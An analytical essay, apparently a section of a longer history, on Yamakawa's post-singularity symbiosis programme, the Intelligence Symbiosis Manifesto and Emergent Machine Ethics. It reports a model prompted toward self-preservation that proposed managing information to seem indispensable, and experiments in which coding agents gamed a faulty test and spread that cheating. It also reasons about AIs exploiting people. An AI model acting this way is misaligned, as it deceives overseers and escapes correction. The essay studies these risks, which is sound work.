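Yamakawa offered PSS as a fallback if other measures fail, not as a replacement for alignment, and called it "humanity's last bastion of survival". He accepted that people might never need its results. In the call for papers for the Workshop on Post-Singularity Symbiosis, he called efforts to control and align AI crucial and argued that PSS matters more the lower humanity's chance of survival is. For example, he argued, raising that chance from 1% to 10% would be a tenfold improvement.

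A simple formula helps to test this. Let *c* be the chance that people keep superintelligence under control or never build it, and assume that they survive if so. Let *s* be their chance of surviving otherwise. Their overall chance is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*s*

If *c* is 50%, raising *s* from 1% to 10% increases the overall chance from 50.5% to 55%. Alignment researchers could achieve slightly more by raising *c* from 50% to 55%. If *c* is only 10%, the same improvement in *s* increases the overall chance from 10.9% to 19%, and alignment researchers would have to nearly double *c* to match it. So Yamakawa is right that PSS is worth more to pessimists. The formula doesn't show whether research could raise *s*, and if *s* starts at 1%, that is probably because there isn't much people can do.

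Because the field has very few researchers, a little work on what to do if control of AI fails seems worthwhile. Preparing for that failure does not imply wanting it.

However, parts of the programme could make loss of control more likely. One guidance topic is preparing to increase intelligence as quickly as possible once superintelligence arrives, including by investing early in physics research so that it doesn't hold up progress. In the flowchart paper, Yamakawa wrote that people might have to deploy reasonably well-aligned superintelligences at the best moment, since they could help with climate change and dangerous technologies. Both proposals could lower *c*. They may be defensible as a bet on a friendly superintelligence, but they don't fit the description of PSS as a last resort.

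### Where the ideas came from

Yamakawa's description of the danger comes largely from English-language work. He cited Bostrom on superintelligence, Bostrom and Omohundro on its drive to preserve itself, and Yudkowsky on the difficulty of keeping human values intact. He cited a book about Yudkowsky's circle by the British journalist Tom Chivers for the claim that a superintelligence would put its own survival before people.

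Yamakawa's response is more his own. Yudkowsky wanted developers to build a friendly AI from the start, and Bostrom wanted them to solve the control problem before anyone built a superintelligence. Yamakawa asked what people should do if developers fail at both. In the sections on how a superintelligent society would develop, he mostly cited his own papers, but he credited Yampolskiy and Russell with earlier work on many of the same subjects. He also cited Tegmark and the American economist Robin Hanson on how people might live afterwards.

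He thought Japanese culture would "undoubtedly" influence PSS, since he is Japanese, and warned that this could bias it. He didn't name a particular influence. In the flowchart paper he had suggested that polytheistic thinking might lead some people to accept AI as a companion, but that they may pay too little attention to the danger. He thought people should recognise the danger and look for ways to coexist.

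### The 2025 workshop

PSS reached an international audience on 3 March 2025 with its own workshop, one of 49 at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Philadelphia. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference* (Alon, Annunziata et al.) states that the organisers accepted 12 papers, on topics such as consciousness, AI rights and brain-machine interfaces. The seven co-chairs included Yamakawa, Hayashi, Okamoto, Kurihara and Doya, so the workshop was largely a meeting of the Japanese circle with guests from abroad.

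Yamakawa opened it with his "benevolent convergence hypothesis", the idea that AI systems will eventually behave peacefully. His paper from the same year, *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025), adopts the more cautious premise that advanced AI "may" converge on benevolent values under certain conditions.

The foreign speakers' views only partly supported the programme. Yampolskiy argued that superintelligence would be impossible to explain, predict or control. This supports Yamakawa's main premise but counts against guidance, since it is hard to steer something if you can't predict how it will respond. Mark Miller of the software company Agoric preferred decentralised systems such as blockchains to central control. He also thought that people would need "universal basic capital", a share of wealth for everyone, once their skills had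 lost their economic value. Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing argued that rule-based safety approaches work better than value-based ones, and wanted formal specifications that computers could check, which is closer to control than to symbiosis.

The prize for best paper went to Taichiro Endo, of Tokyo Gakugei University and the company Kaname Project, for a method of supporting AI's moral development. *Beyond Control* (2025), a LessWrong post that seems to describe the same research, reports an experiment in which the researchers generated 70 moral dilemmas, trained a language model on examples based on 50 of them, and kept 20 for testing. After training, the model gave answers at the highest stage of a scale from the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. The lowest stage on this scale is obeying to avoid punishment, and the highest is following universal ethical principles.

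They also instructed the model to put its own survival first and asked how it could eliminate human interference. Without the extra training, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested managing information so that people would see it as "beneficial and indispensable". The trained model promised coexistence and mutual understanding, and expressed hope that people would naturally recognise it as "beneficial and indispensable".

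The trained model gave a nicer answer but kept the same goal. Written answers can't show whether it learned better values or only learned to sound nicer. The method also requires developers to choose the training examples and change the model's parameters, which they can do only while they still control the model.

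## The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto and Emergent Machine Ethics, 2025 to 2026

In 2024 Yamakawa presented Post-Singularity Symbiosis (PSS) as a fallback in case people lost control of superintelligence. By mid-2025 he was promoting coexistence with AI as humanity's best plan. He designed an organisation that AIs were supposed to trust, published a manifesto for people to sign, and worked with colleagues on a framework for studying how machines might develop their own ethics.

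### An organisation for AIs to trust

On 27 February, four days before the PSS workshop in Philadelphia, Yamakawa (2025) described the Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement (NAIA) in *Proposing Human Survival Strategy based on the NAIA Vision*. The plan builds on his benevolent convergence hypothesis, which he stressed was unproven. Under the plan, if the hypothesis is true, people should try to make the convergence happen sooner and avoid extinction in the meantime.

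He proposed four measures. Researchers would help AIs develop their own ethical standards. Developers would align AIs with human values and monitor them, both in moderation. Governments would try to prevent wars, partly because AIs need working power stations and data centres and so have less reason to turn against people who keep these running.

Yamakawa wanted moderately strict rules because very strict ones would give an AI a reason to get around them, while very lax ones would let rogue AIs multiply. A few rules, such as a ban on large-scale harm, would be non-negotiable.

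Suppose an AI gets 6 units of whatever it wants by obeying the rules. If it rebels, it has a 10% chance of getting 50 units and otherwise gets nothing. Rebellion is worth 5 units on average, so it obeys. Now suppose stricter rules cut the value of obedience to 4. If they don't affect its chance of success in a rebellion, the AI does better by rebelling, as Yamakawa feared. But if they also halve that chance, rebellion is worth only 2.5 and it still obeys. Strict rules are therefore most likely to backfire against an AI that is too strong for them to stop, and the case for moderation is weaker while AIs are weak.

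The NAIA organisation would be a point of contact between people and AIs, with selected AIs as advisers. Yamakawa wanted AIs to trust it more than any other human organisation. It would also audit AIs, adjust their freedom according to the results, and perhaps have kill switches. These roles are hard to combine, because while an AI might respect an organisation that could switch it off, it is hard to see why it would trust that organisation more than a charity campaigning for its freedom.

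The proposal had little impact on LessWrong, where Yamakawa's profile page shows it with a score of −2 and no comments.

### The manifesto

The manifesto of 13 June 2025 is a single sentence. Its signatories declare that the "most promising route to a sustainable future" is to let humans, AIs and other intelligences live in symbiosis, "protecting each other's well-being and averting catastrophic risks". They could sign under their own names or anonymously.

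The announcement, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, presented the manifesto as a Japanese alternative to the Western emphasis on guardrails and alignment, and appealed to Japan's tradition of welcoming robots as companions. It listed nine early signatories, including the neural network theorist Shunichi Amari, a manga artist and a science fiction writer. The three signatories based abroad, Roman Yampolskiy, Mark Miller and Evan Miyazono, had all spoken at the PSS workshop in March.

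The announcement also listed five lines of activity, including encouraging the most advanced AIs to respect the well-being of diverse intelligences and helping human society adapt to changing values. The oddest is the short-term suppression of human conflicts "that are harmful to frontier AIs". This would include a nuclear war, which people and AIs both have reason to prevent, but it could also include a labor strike at a chip factory, which most people would not want suppressed to protect AIs.

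In *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, Yamakawa invited people hesitant to sign the manifesto to join a series of public discussions. He held four between July and December 2025. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter stated a goal of thousands of signatures in its invitation to the first, *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*. A week later, Yamakawa reported nearly 200 in *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*.

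According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, the speakers gave four reasons for the slow growth. Some people expect AI to overtake humanity too quickly for symbiosis to be realistic. Christians may believe that humans should rule the world. Employees of AI companies can't easily contradict their employers, who describe AI as a tool. And people may have an instinctive fear of a being cleverer than they are. Unlike the other reasons, the worry about speed is an argument that the manifesto is wrong, so better publicity won't answer it.

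One of the speakers, AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara, had signed the manifesto almost by reflex, which he attributed to a childhood love of Astro Boy. He argued that people can live in symbiosis with a tool, and gave shogi as an example. When shogi programs began to challenge professional players, some programmers received threats. Professionals now train with the programs, and the champion Sota Fujii has made the game more popular than ever.

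Shogi is a good example of people adapting to machines that outplay them, but a shogi program does not compete with Fujii for housing or electricity. The manifesto is needed only if future AIs have goals that can conflict with people's.

### Does coexistence require solved alignment?

A commenter on the announcement objected that people would have to solve the alignment or control problem before they could coexist as equals with a superintelligence. Otherwise, the commenter argued, the superintelligence would eventually do something catastrophic.

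Another commenter replied that the manifesto implies spending more on alignment and control, and doesn't require an equal relationship. It also encourages people to look for ways to keep some symbiosis if control fails. The commenter had in mind a superintelligence that is neither fully aligned nor fully misaligned, and thought the chance of this was not negligible.

The reply is correct that the signed sentence doesn't mention equality, but the announcement explicitly called for "equal coexistence with AI", so the objector had not misread the announcement.

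A partially aligned superintelligence that cared about people only slightly might still leave Earth alone if it could collect the sunlight that doesn't reach Earth. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so the superintelligence would give up very little by sparing people. But until it can leave Earth, it has only the planet's resources, and sparing people could mean giving up a lot of them. Slight concern might not be enough for people to survive that period.

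Even in this hopeful case, the machine's slight concern for people has to come from some success at alignment or from luck. The objection is correct about a superintelligence that doesn't care about people at all, but the reply gives a reason to plan for one that cares a little. That makes symbiosis reasonable to study, but it doesn't support the claim people are asked to sign, that symbiosis is humanity's "most promising route".

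### The immune system, the treaty and the human organisations

At the first dialogue, Yamakawa presented four things people would need in order to live with advanced AIs: emergent machine ethics, an AI immune system, a mutual benefit treaty and resilient human organisations.

The most concrete idea is the immune system, a global network with no central controller in which AIs would watch one another, detect harmful activity, and isolate or shut down the AIs responsible. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes the system's main target as an "agent chain reaction", an unforeseen cascade set off by interactions among AI agents. Kurihara's flash crash is an example. The speakers wanted the system to react quickly, for example by noticing that a program is using abnormal amounts of computing power and shutting it down within ten seconds.

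At that speed nobody has time to check for mistakes. If 100 of a million agents are rogue, and the system catches 99% of the rogues and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others, it will shut down 99 rogues and about 1,000 harmless agents. If some of the harmless ones were running hospitals or power grids, the shutdowns could start a cascade of their own, much as a real immune system can attack the body. Pausing suspects instead of deleting them would limit the damage, but pausing an agent that runs a power grid would still cause a blackout.

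Kazuya Saginawa, the head of bitgrit, explained that his company vouches for AI models by issuing digital certificates, which show who made a model and that nobody has tampered with it. People in its community also audit the model. The certificates would help against counterfeits, but they can't show how a genuine model will behave once it starts working with others.

Saginawa also asked how a society of AIs with diverse beliefs would decide what counts as deviant. Yamakawa answered that disputes about facts should settle as evidence accumulates, while disputes about values need higher-level rules that let different values coexist. Such rules work well for religion, since two neighbours can worship differently, but less well when AIs want to cover farmland with data centres and the farmers object, because any rule has to give the land to one side.

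Yusuke Hayashi of ALIGN proposed "cognitive warfare against AI" for cases where people can't physically shut AIs down. People would instead try to change the beliefs of a whole group of agents with messages, as in an election campaign. False messages would damage trust in the same way as Yamakawa's earlier idea of bluffing about a kill switch, but true warnings would not.

The mutual benefit treaty would be an international agreement under which people and AIs defend themselves together and run these systems worldwide. The resilient human organisations would be decentralised groups that AIs trust. They would help lead a transition from human leadership to joint leadership, and then to AI leadership.

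In the last stage, people would have no obvious way to enforce the treaty, so it would last only while AIs wanted to keep it or gained something from it. When someone at the first dialogue asked what humans could offer, Yamakawa suggested that AIs could learn from the robustness and redundancy that biological societies have developed over a long time. But AIs could learn much of this from biology textbooks, and they would no longer need humans for it once they had learned it.

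Choosing organisations because AIs trust them is also risky. AIs might trust the groups that ask the least of them, and those groups would then speak for everyone else.

### Three objections to control

Emergent Machine Ethics (EME) is meant to give AIs a reason to keep such a treaty. Yamakawa, Rafal Rzepka, Taichiro Endo and Ryutaro Ichise published the framework on LessWrong in December 2025. Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machine Ethics*, contrasted a "control paradigm", in which people try to keep AI under their control, with a "symbiosis paradigm". They raised three objections to control:

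1. **Scale.** Human supervision can't keep up as AI improves. Training on human feedback works at first, but people can't judge the work of a superintelligence.
2. **Changing values.** Human values change over time, so an AI with values fixed in advance will eventually be out of date.
3. **Many agents.** Even if people can control one AI, they may be unable to control what emerges when many AIs interact.

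The objection about scale is serious, and alignment researchers have worried about it for years. Many of them hope to use AIs to supervise other AIs, and EME also relies on AIs to evaluate one another. Both approaches face much the same problem, because people who can't judge a superintelligence's work can't easily tell whether its evaluators are judging it well.

The objection about changing values applies only to some kinds of alignment. The machine in Russell's assistance game keeps learning what people want, so it can adapt when they change their minds. Some values should stay fixed in any case, such as the rule that an AI may not kill people.

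The objection about many agents is the most persuasive, because programs that each behave well can still cause a crash together. But it applies at least as strongly to a framework based on the hope that good ethics will emerge from the same interactions.

Yamakawa and colleagues concluded that control becomes infeasible in the era of superintelligence, but their objections to control show only that it will be difficult. Even if control is infeasible, symbiosis might fail too. They partly accepted this, writing that convergence on good ethics was a hope and not inevitable.

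### How EME is supposed to work

The aim is "co-creative ethics", which Yamakawa and colleagues defined as symbiosis-promoting norms that humans, AIs and hybrids of the two form for themselves by interacting. Because the norms must promote symbiosis, the definition excludes a stable norm of ignoring people, even if a group of AIs developed it by interacting. The difficult question is what makes one kind of norm emerge instead of the other.

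The framework's Ethics Emergence Dynamics component is meant to answer it. Researchers would use game theory and simulations of many learning agents to find the conditions under which co-creative ethics is stable. They would also study whether limits on computing power or communication could encourage cooperation. For example, an agent with too little memory to do a job alone may have to work with others.

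The Inter-Intelligence Evaluation System would let humans, AIs and hybrids judge one another's conduct without a central authority. Engineers would need ways to combine many judgements, check whether the judges are reliable and respond to misconduct. One use would be to help AIs refuse to take part in building weapons or malicious software.

Human Co-creation Groundwork covers what people do at the start. It reuses standard alignment methods, such as training an AI to imitate people, inferring people's goals from their behaviour, and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Ordinary alignment tries to keep an AI's values in place permanently, but Yamakawa and colleagues wanted EME to use these methods to give AIs a good starting point for developing their own ethics. Developers would explain the reasons for each value, allow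 more autonomy over time and treat errors as chances to learn. Later, AIs would in turn help people improve their own ethics.

Suppose two companies use Constitutional AI to teach the same model not to help make nerve gas, and one of them follows Emergent Machine Ethics (EME). The two copies may behave identically at first. If a copy starts to disagree with its makers, the conventional company retrains it, while the EME company has to decide whether the disagreement is moral progress or a malfunction. EME gives no test for telling these apart, so the company would presumably want to keep the ability to retrain the model, which is a form of control.

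Yamakawa and colleagues also suggested that how people treat today's AIs may shape a superintelligence's view of humanity. This is possible, though a superintelligence may not hold grudges or feel gratitude. Treating AIs decently takes little effort, so it could be worth doing even if it is unlikely to help.

The paper reports no experiments. Yamakawa and colleagues described EME as a theoretical framework and left the mathematics of convergence, the simulations and a prototype of the evaluation system to future work.

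### Peace among AIs without peace for people

They suggested one mathematical tool, the evolutionarily stable strategy. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, a few newcomers with a different strategy can't do better and spread. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard game, shows how cooperation might last. The payoffs here are illustrative and don't come from any study of AI.

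Two AIs each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 units if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. After each round, they play again with probability *w*.

Suppose nearly all AIs are reciprocators, which cooperate until a partner cheats and then cheat that partner in every later round. Two reciprocators can each expect a total of 3/(1 − *w*). An AI that always cheats gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after that, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation does at least as well when

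*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If *w* is 0.9, a reciprocator expects 30 units and a cheat only 14. If *w* is 0.2, the reciprocator expects 3.75 and the cheat 5.25. So cooperation can resist cheats if the players are likely enough to meet again.

Even this peace isn't perfectly secure. An AI that always cooperates also gets 3 units a round among reciprocators, so such AIs can become common, especially if they save effort by not checking what their partners do. Cheats can prosper once there are enough of these AIs.

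Now suppose one player is humanity, and people can't retaliate, perhaps because they depend on an AI for food and electricity and have to keep cooperating whatever it does. The AI gets 5 units a round by cheating and 3 by cooperating. If *w* is 0.9, it expects 50 units in total from cheating and 30 from cooperating. Cheating is better for every value of *w*, so a longer relationship doesn't protect people.

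The same AI should still cooperate with other AIs, because they can retaliate. A society of AIs could therefore be peaceful, stable and fair among its members while it exploits people, and the mathematics of cooperation among equals does not rule this out.

Other AIs could protect people from an AI that cheats by refusing to cooperate with it. Suppose an AI plays once with people and once with each of two other AIs in every round, and both AIs will stop cooperating with it if it cheats people. Cheating people earns it an extra 2 units a round, but from the next round it loses 2 units with each of the other AIs. The AI does better by treating people fairly if *w* is above 0.5.

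But each AI that joins the boycott gives up 2 units a round, because it now gets 1 from that partner instead of 3. It has no reason to accept this loss unless it cares about people or expects others to punish it for staying out. Besides saying that AIs will have norms, EME would have to explain how they come to care about people or how a rule of punishing AIs that stay out gets started.

### How cheating spreads among agents

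By late 2026 there was good experimental evidence on how norms spread among AI agents, though it came from outside the Japanese circle. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments run at Harvard Business School with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for checking its code contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents from tailoring their code to the tests and told them to stop and report the problem if they couldn't finish. An honest agent either submitted correct code that failed or reported the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the test's wrong answer.

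Many agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, usually with a label showing whether each had been accepted. The rates below come from separate experiments, all with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
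| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |

The last row matters most for EME's evaluation system. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

With a reviewer that good, most of the damage comes from the cheats it catches. Suppose it approves 10 cheats and rejects 1,710, and a different new agent sees each one. At the rates in the table, about 9 agents will cheat after seeing an approved cheat and about 580 after seeing a rejected one. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different experiments, but making the reviewer even more accurate would hardly help.

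Vaid offered two explanations for the spread. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and several gave this as their reason. A cheat also shows them a method that works. The second would explain why rejected cheats still spread. Honest code also failed the faulty test, so when a program assigned the labels, it marked honest work as rejected too. Agents therefore couldn't infer from a rejection that honest work would do any better.

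The reviewer and the agents it failed to deter were copies of the same model. The model could recognise cheating in others' work and still cheat in its own. A system of mutual evaluation could therefore contain many agents that judge others' work very well but behave badly themselves.

In another experiment, Vaid arranged 256 agents in a network, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and deliberately included one that cheated. Over the next few rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. This resembles the agent chain reaction that Yamakawa and Saginawa described. Bitgrit's certificates would not have stopped it, because every agent was a genuine, unmodified model.

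Some results are more encouraging for the immune system. When honest agents in the network warned their neighbours that the test was faulty, cheating stayed at 12% instead of reaching 30%. In smaller teams where one member had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. These warnings were true, so they are an honest version of Hayashi's idea of influencing agents with messages.

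After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, but 82% cheated if it showed that it had been. An evaluation system should therefore warn agents before it approves anything, and hide rejected work from everyone except the evaluators. Vaid suggested testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading. But hiding them would make the system less open and the evaluators harder for other agents to check.

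Behavior also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that what developers do before a model meets other agents can matter a lot, which supports the groundwork part of EME and ordinary alignment equally. Other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

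The cheating didn't always persist. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Copying a cheat is also very different from turning on humanity. But the study directly tests what happens when AIs learn norms from one another, and they learned the wrong one from a single example. EME needs to explain how to make good norms spread as easily.

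### A chapter inside ALIGN

On 1 January 2026 Yamakawa's campaign became a permanent part of ALIGN as the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter (2026). Its council of 14 includes Yamakawa, Endo, Matsubara and Saginawa, as well as a philosopher of law, a phenomenologist, a sociologist of risk, and bioshok, a writer with about 28,000 followers on X who explains AI risk to the public. The council is a broader group than the computer scientists and neuroscientists who started WBAI, though Yamakawa chairs both organisations.

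The chapter invited researchers to work on the AI immune system and EME, but had not yet written its mission when it opened. The latest news on its website is from 1 March 2026, when it relaunched the site and published a logo. Its record is modest given its aim of preparing for superintelligence, though most of its members have other jobs.

EME did reach an audience abroad. On 27 January 2026 it was half the subject of a workshop on machine ethics at the AAAI conference in Singapore. In a paper for the workshop, Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, used Aristotle's classification of governments to compare three futures:

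| Future | If rulers seek the common good | If they serve themselves |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant AI | Monarchy | Tyranny |
| A few competing AIs | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| An ecosystem of AIs and people | Polity | Mob rule |

Inoue preferred the ecosystem, which Yamakawa had described in 2017, and argued that AIs would want to keep it stable because its collapse would threaten their own goals. This is plausible, but AIs could keep their ecosystem stable without keeping people in it. A natural ecosystem can stay stable long after a species disappears. Britain's woods, for example, have survived for centuries without wild wolves.

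The paper also contains no experiments. Inoue treated the three futures as thought experiments, which is fair, but by early 2026 EME had gained another theory and still had no data of its own.

### Similar proposals in London, San Francisco and Beijing

The manifesto's organisers called it a "globally distinctive" Japanese initiative. Yamakawa and colleagues were more modest about EME, naming two foreign proposals, After Alignment and Organic Alignment, as its theoretical foundation.

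The phrase "After Alignment" comes from Benjamin Bratton, an American philosopher of technology. Antikythera's *After Alignment* (2023), for a lecture in London that June, is about whether aligning AI to human wishes is useful or a "dubious metaphysics". Bratton wanted to steer machine intelligence towards "planetary sapience", which the Long Now Foundation explains as the Earth coming to understand itself through a shell of satellites, cables and computers.

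Organic Alignment comes from Softmax, a San Francisco company with about ten people. *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup* names Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin as the company's founders. Softmax's *scaling alignment* compares a well-aligned group to a body, in which liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs but share the goal of keeping the body healthy. It argues that alignment by control works best on weak AI, where it is needed least. Softmax runs simulations in which agents in simple games try to learn to align with one another, so it has started on the kind of experiment that EME only proposes.

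The comparison with a body should worry people as much as it reassures them, because a healthy body kills billions of its own cells every day. A commenter on *Alignment first, intelligence later* raised the related concern that organically aligned AIs might come to see humans as parasites instead of useful parts of the whole. Shear has accepted that the method can fail, and in an exchange quoted in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, he compared its failures to cancer and the failures of hierarchical control to coups.

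Yamakawa and colleagues thought their approach differed from these two mainly in how it deals with disasters that people cause. In Yamakawa's vision, nuclear war and bioterrorism result from humanity's tendency to fight, and a friendly superintelligence would manage the most dangerous technologies. This follows from his worry in 2017 about a world where almost anyone could destroy humanity. It would also make the outcome worse if the superintelligence turned out to be unfriendly, because it would already control the weapons.

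The closest parallel comes from Beijing, where Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argued in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* that people can't simply impose their values on a superintelligence. In their view, humans and AIs should shape the values of a symbiotic society together, and human values will also have to change. They wanted to give AIs a sense of self and empathy while people can still control them, and cited early experiments, some by members of their own team, in which agents learned to put others first in dilemmas.

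However, Zeng and colleagues kept people in charge for longer. They combined empathy with outside supervision, fixed red lines and a "human-centered ultimate decision". If the attempt to teach empathy fails, people can still notice and intervene as long as supervision works. EME includes no fallback as definite as this, although Yamakawa had included kill switches in the NAIA Vision ten months earlier.

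Yamakawa developed the goal of symbiosis independently of these groups. He had described an ecosystem of humans and AIs by 2017, six years before Bratton's lecture, and he called for "mutual alignment" with superintelligence in 2024, before the 2025 papers from San Francisco and Beijing. The scientific part of EME draws much more on work from abroad. It combines evolutionary game theory with machine learning methods developed largely in the United States, and starts from Omohundro and Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence.

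The comparison also casts doubt on the claim that Japanese culture explains the preference for symbiosis. Softmax, whose founders work in San Francisco, rejects hierarchical control as firmly as Yamakawa does. Zeng and colleagues quote the Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming, yet they want people to have the final say.
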